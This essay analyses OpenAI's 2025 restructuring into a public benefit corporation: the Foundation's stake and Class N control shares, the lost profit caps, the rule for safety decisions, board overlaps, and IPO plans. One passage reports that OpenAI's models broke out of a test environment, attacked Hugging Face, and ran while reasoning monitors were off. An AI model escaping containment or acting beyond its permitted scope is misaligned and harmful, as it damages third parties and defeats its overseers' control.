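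## Who controls OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, which OpenAI valued at $130 billion. An updated version of Levine's diagram could therefore label the charity "MONEY" as well as Microsoft. The foundation also kept formal control through a separate class of shares.

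In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reports that OpenAI set out in 2024 to remove its nonprofit's control, partly to reassure investors whom Altman's firing had alarmed. Former employees, Nobel laureates and more than fifty Californian nonprofits objected, and on 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. Many people took this as a victory for the public, but SoftBank's finance chief said that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed". SoftBank could have taken back $10 billion of its investment if the restructuring fell through.

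The attorneys general of California and Delaware could still have blocked the revised plan, but they let it through on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's conditions, and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar ones.

### Who owns the shares

When the deal closed, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of the company, and current and former employees and other investors held 47 per cent. Later figures are less reliable. An unofficial table of shareholdings that circulated in April 2026 gave the Foundation 25.8 per cent, according to the news website Parameter. Particle.news' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft’s 17x Gain, SoftBank’s Big Position*, which calls the same table a reconstruction, gives Microsoft 26.79 per cent and SoftBank 11.66 per cent.

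The first two of those percentages look high. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, which brought its valuation to $852 billion. If it issued new shares for the whole sum, existing shareholders' percentages should have shrunk by about a seventh, leaving the Foundation with roughly 22 per cent. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, or about 23 per cent of $852 billion. So the Foundation's share has probably fallen by a few percentage points since the restructuring.

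Even so, the charity is rich. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on its tax filing. The charity began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares.

### Control without ownership

The Foundation's formal control comes from the Class N shares, which only it holds, and does not depend on any of these percentages. The shares give its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them. In an ordinary company, an investor who sells shares loses votes. But the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the whole PBC board, as Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

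This also means OpenAI can sell new shares without weakening the Foundation's control. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors, with an exception for an existing class. It needs the same approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue more Class N shares.

The Foundation can give up its Class N shares, but only its own board can decide to do so. Under the memorandum, the Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to anything that would materially weaken the shares. This gives him time to respond but no power to veto the change, although he keeps his ordinary powers over charities.

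The nonprofit's control is less direct than it was in 2023, when its board fired Altman itself. The Foundation can now appoint and remove the PBC's directors, but the memorandum doesn't give it the power to hire or fire the chief executive. If the directors wanted to keep Altman, the Foundation would first have to replace them. Zvi Mowshowitz regretted this in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* and warned that the extra step could matter a great deal in a fast-moving situation. In November 2023 the staff took about three days to organise against the board, and a slower procedure would have given them more time.

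The employees also still have leverage. The memorandum doesn't stop them from threatening to leave again, and they now have shares with no cap on their value. A former employee who signed the 2023 letter told Lovely that people had "millions of dollars on the line" at the time, when OpenAI was worth a small fraction of what it is today.

### What the charity gave up

Levine turned from control to ownership in *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024). He asked whether Microsoft owned the company, and quoted a Wall Street Journal report on how Microsoft's nearly $14 billion investment in a nonprofit should become equity in a for-profit company. The section's heading, "Waterfall", is a finance term for the order in which people with claims on a business get paid.

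Converting the old capped claims into shares was difficult because no fixed percentage of the company was equivalent to them. An investor with a capped claim might take a large part of the profits if OpenAI did moderately well, but only a tiny part if it did extremely well.

*OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (2025), published the day after OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, gives Levine's "dumb simple model" of the company: a nonprofit in control, a for-profit business beneath it, and investors with complicated claims on the future profits. The restructuring that October mainly changed those claims, and everyone now holds ordinary shares that rise and fall in value together.

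How much this cost the charity depends on how high the caps were. Mowshowitz reports that Levine estimated the old cap at about $272 billion. The table below shows what that cap would mean if investors had collected the first $272 billion, the charity had received everything above it, and nobody had invested later.

| Total paid to all holders | Charity's part under the old cap | Foundation's part at 26 per cent |
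|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.73 trillion | $780 billion |

On these assumptions, the charity gains from the new deal if OpenAI pays out less than about $370 billion in total, and loses if it pays out more. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low even when he made it, and OpenAI has raised more money since. A higher cap would raise the break-even point. The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI has described the extra shares only as "significant".

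Mowshowitz calls the restructuring a theft of more than $250 billion, and perhaps more than $500 billion. "Theft" is a strong word for a deal that the charity's own board approved unanimously after taking advice from independent financial advisers. But he has a good point about OpenAI's main justification, that it needed to raise money. Its lawyers wrote to California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the unusual structure. That is a reason to sell new shares without a cap on returns, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should also remove the caps for Microsoft and other early investors, who had already invested on those terms.

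Musk had sued to stop the conversion, arguing that the nonprofit was abandoning its charitable purpose. He lost because he filed his claims too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether the charity got a fair deal.

### The rule for safety decisions

Under the old operating agreement, the mission came before profit. The directors of a PBC have to balance the two. In May 2025 Lovely noted that nobody had yet held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its mission. The Foundation can dismiss directors who neglect the mission, but this power doesn't change their legal duties.

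The attorneys general restored the mission's old priority for safety and security decisions. On these issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors should therefore think about shareholders when voting on the price of ChatGPT, but must ignore them when voting on whether a model is too dangerous to release. Not For Private Gain called this "a critical foundational requirement".

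Many decisions are harder to classify. Suppose engineers find a training method that makes a model cheaper and more capable but also harder to monitor. Whether to use it is both a commercial and a safety decision, and the directors' legal duty depends on how they classify it. Aguilar and Bracy complain that the company's articles don't define "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain found no public explanation from OpenAI of how it interprets the phrase.

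According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades OpenAI's compliance with the agreement, OpenAI also dropped the explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. This may have little practical effect, because a conscientious director could still conclude that dangerous AI does not benefit humanity.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's, though he may attend the PBC board's meetings as an observer. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), however, Altman or someone he designates makes the day-to-day decisions to release models. The committee must therefore know enough to halt a release when needed.

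Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that it had held up other models by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the charity's directors have real control over an important part of the business. It would be stronger evidence if we knew which models the committee delayed and for how long, since a week's delay to a minor release would hardly affect OpenAI.

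In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". It also says that the company took a week to realise its own models were behind the attack, and that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning had not been running on those tests.

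The attack happened during testing, so the power to halt a release would not have prevented it. The committee's remit also covers model development, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. They depend on the company's managers for information, as the nonprofit board did in 2023.

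### Too much power or too little will?

People worry about the Foundation for opposite reasons. One fear is that it will sacrifice shareholders' interests. Its directors can put the mission ahead of the share price, and the shareholders can't replace them. If the Foundation sold its equity, it would no longer share in the losses its decisions caused. Aguilar and Bracy warn that these governance risks "could backfire on shareholders at any moment". They are unusual defenders of OpenAI's investors, since they belong to a coalition of more than fifty nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, but they describe the risk accurately.

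The other fear is that the Foundation will never act against the company, because nearly the same people run both. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for naming a second Foundation-only director. Christiano attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

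If the Foundation's board decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four of the other nine directors to overrule the PBC. Those four would be voting against the PBC's board, on which they also sit. In 2023 the three outside directors needed only one more vote for a majority.

Counting overlapping seats may make the Foundation look weaker than it is. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, whereas three of the six did in 2023. But several others have business ties to it. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The chair, Bret Taylor, is also chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. Ten state attorneys general have asked the US Securities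 and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine Altman's dealings.

The Foundation's wealth may be a bigger obstacle than any of these ties. Almost all of it is in OpenAI shares, so a safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the charity nearly $20 billion it could have spent on medical research. OpenAI says this is an advantage because it aligns the charity's incentives with the company's growth. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

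If the Foundation sold its shares, this problem would ease but the first one would get worse. With its money elsewhere, the Foundation could afford to halt a lucrative model. Safety advocates want that, but it is also what shareholders have most reason to fear.

So far the second fear fits the evidence better. The committee's delays are the only known occasions since 2023 when the charity's directors have restrained the business, and investors have paid enormous prices for shares that give them no say in choosing directors. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the for-profit. Kolter's later testimony makes that claim hard to defend. It also makes it hard to defend the conclusion of law professor Maroussia Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that leading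 AI companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest".

Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, divides control differently. Stokel-Walker reports that a trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of" the trustees. He also found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that the board should decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's memorandum gives that power to a named committee, though most of the directors of OpenAI's charity also sit on the company's board.

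### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI is preparing to list its shares. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration with the SEC but had not decided on timing (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Brockman said in November that the company would be ready in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027.

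OpenAI still needs private money before its IPO. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, and it is now seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. These investors can't vote out a director, but they can refuse to buy shares at the price OpenAI wants.

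A listing would give OpenAI many more shareholders who cannot choose its directors. Aguilar and Bracy want the SEC to pause the sale or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses what the charity's control could cost shareholders. Not For Private Gain has the opposite concern, that the charity might lose its powers in the listing, and has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contractual powers will survive.
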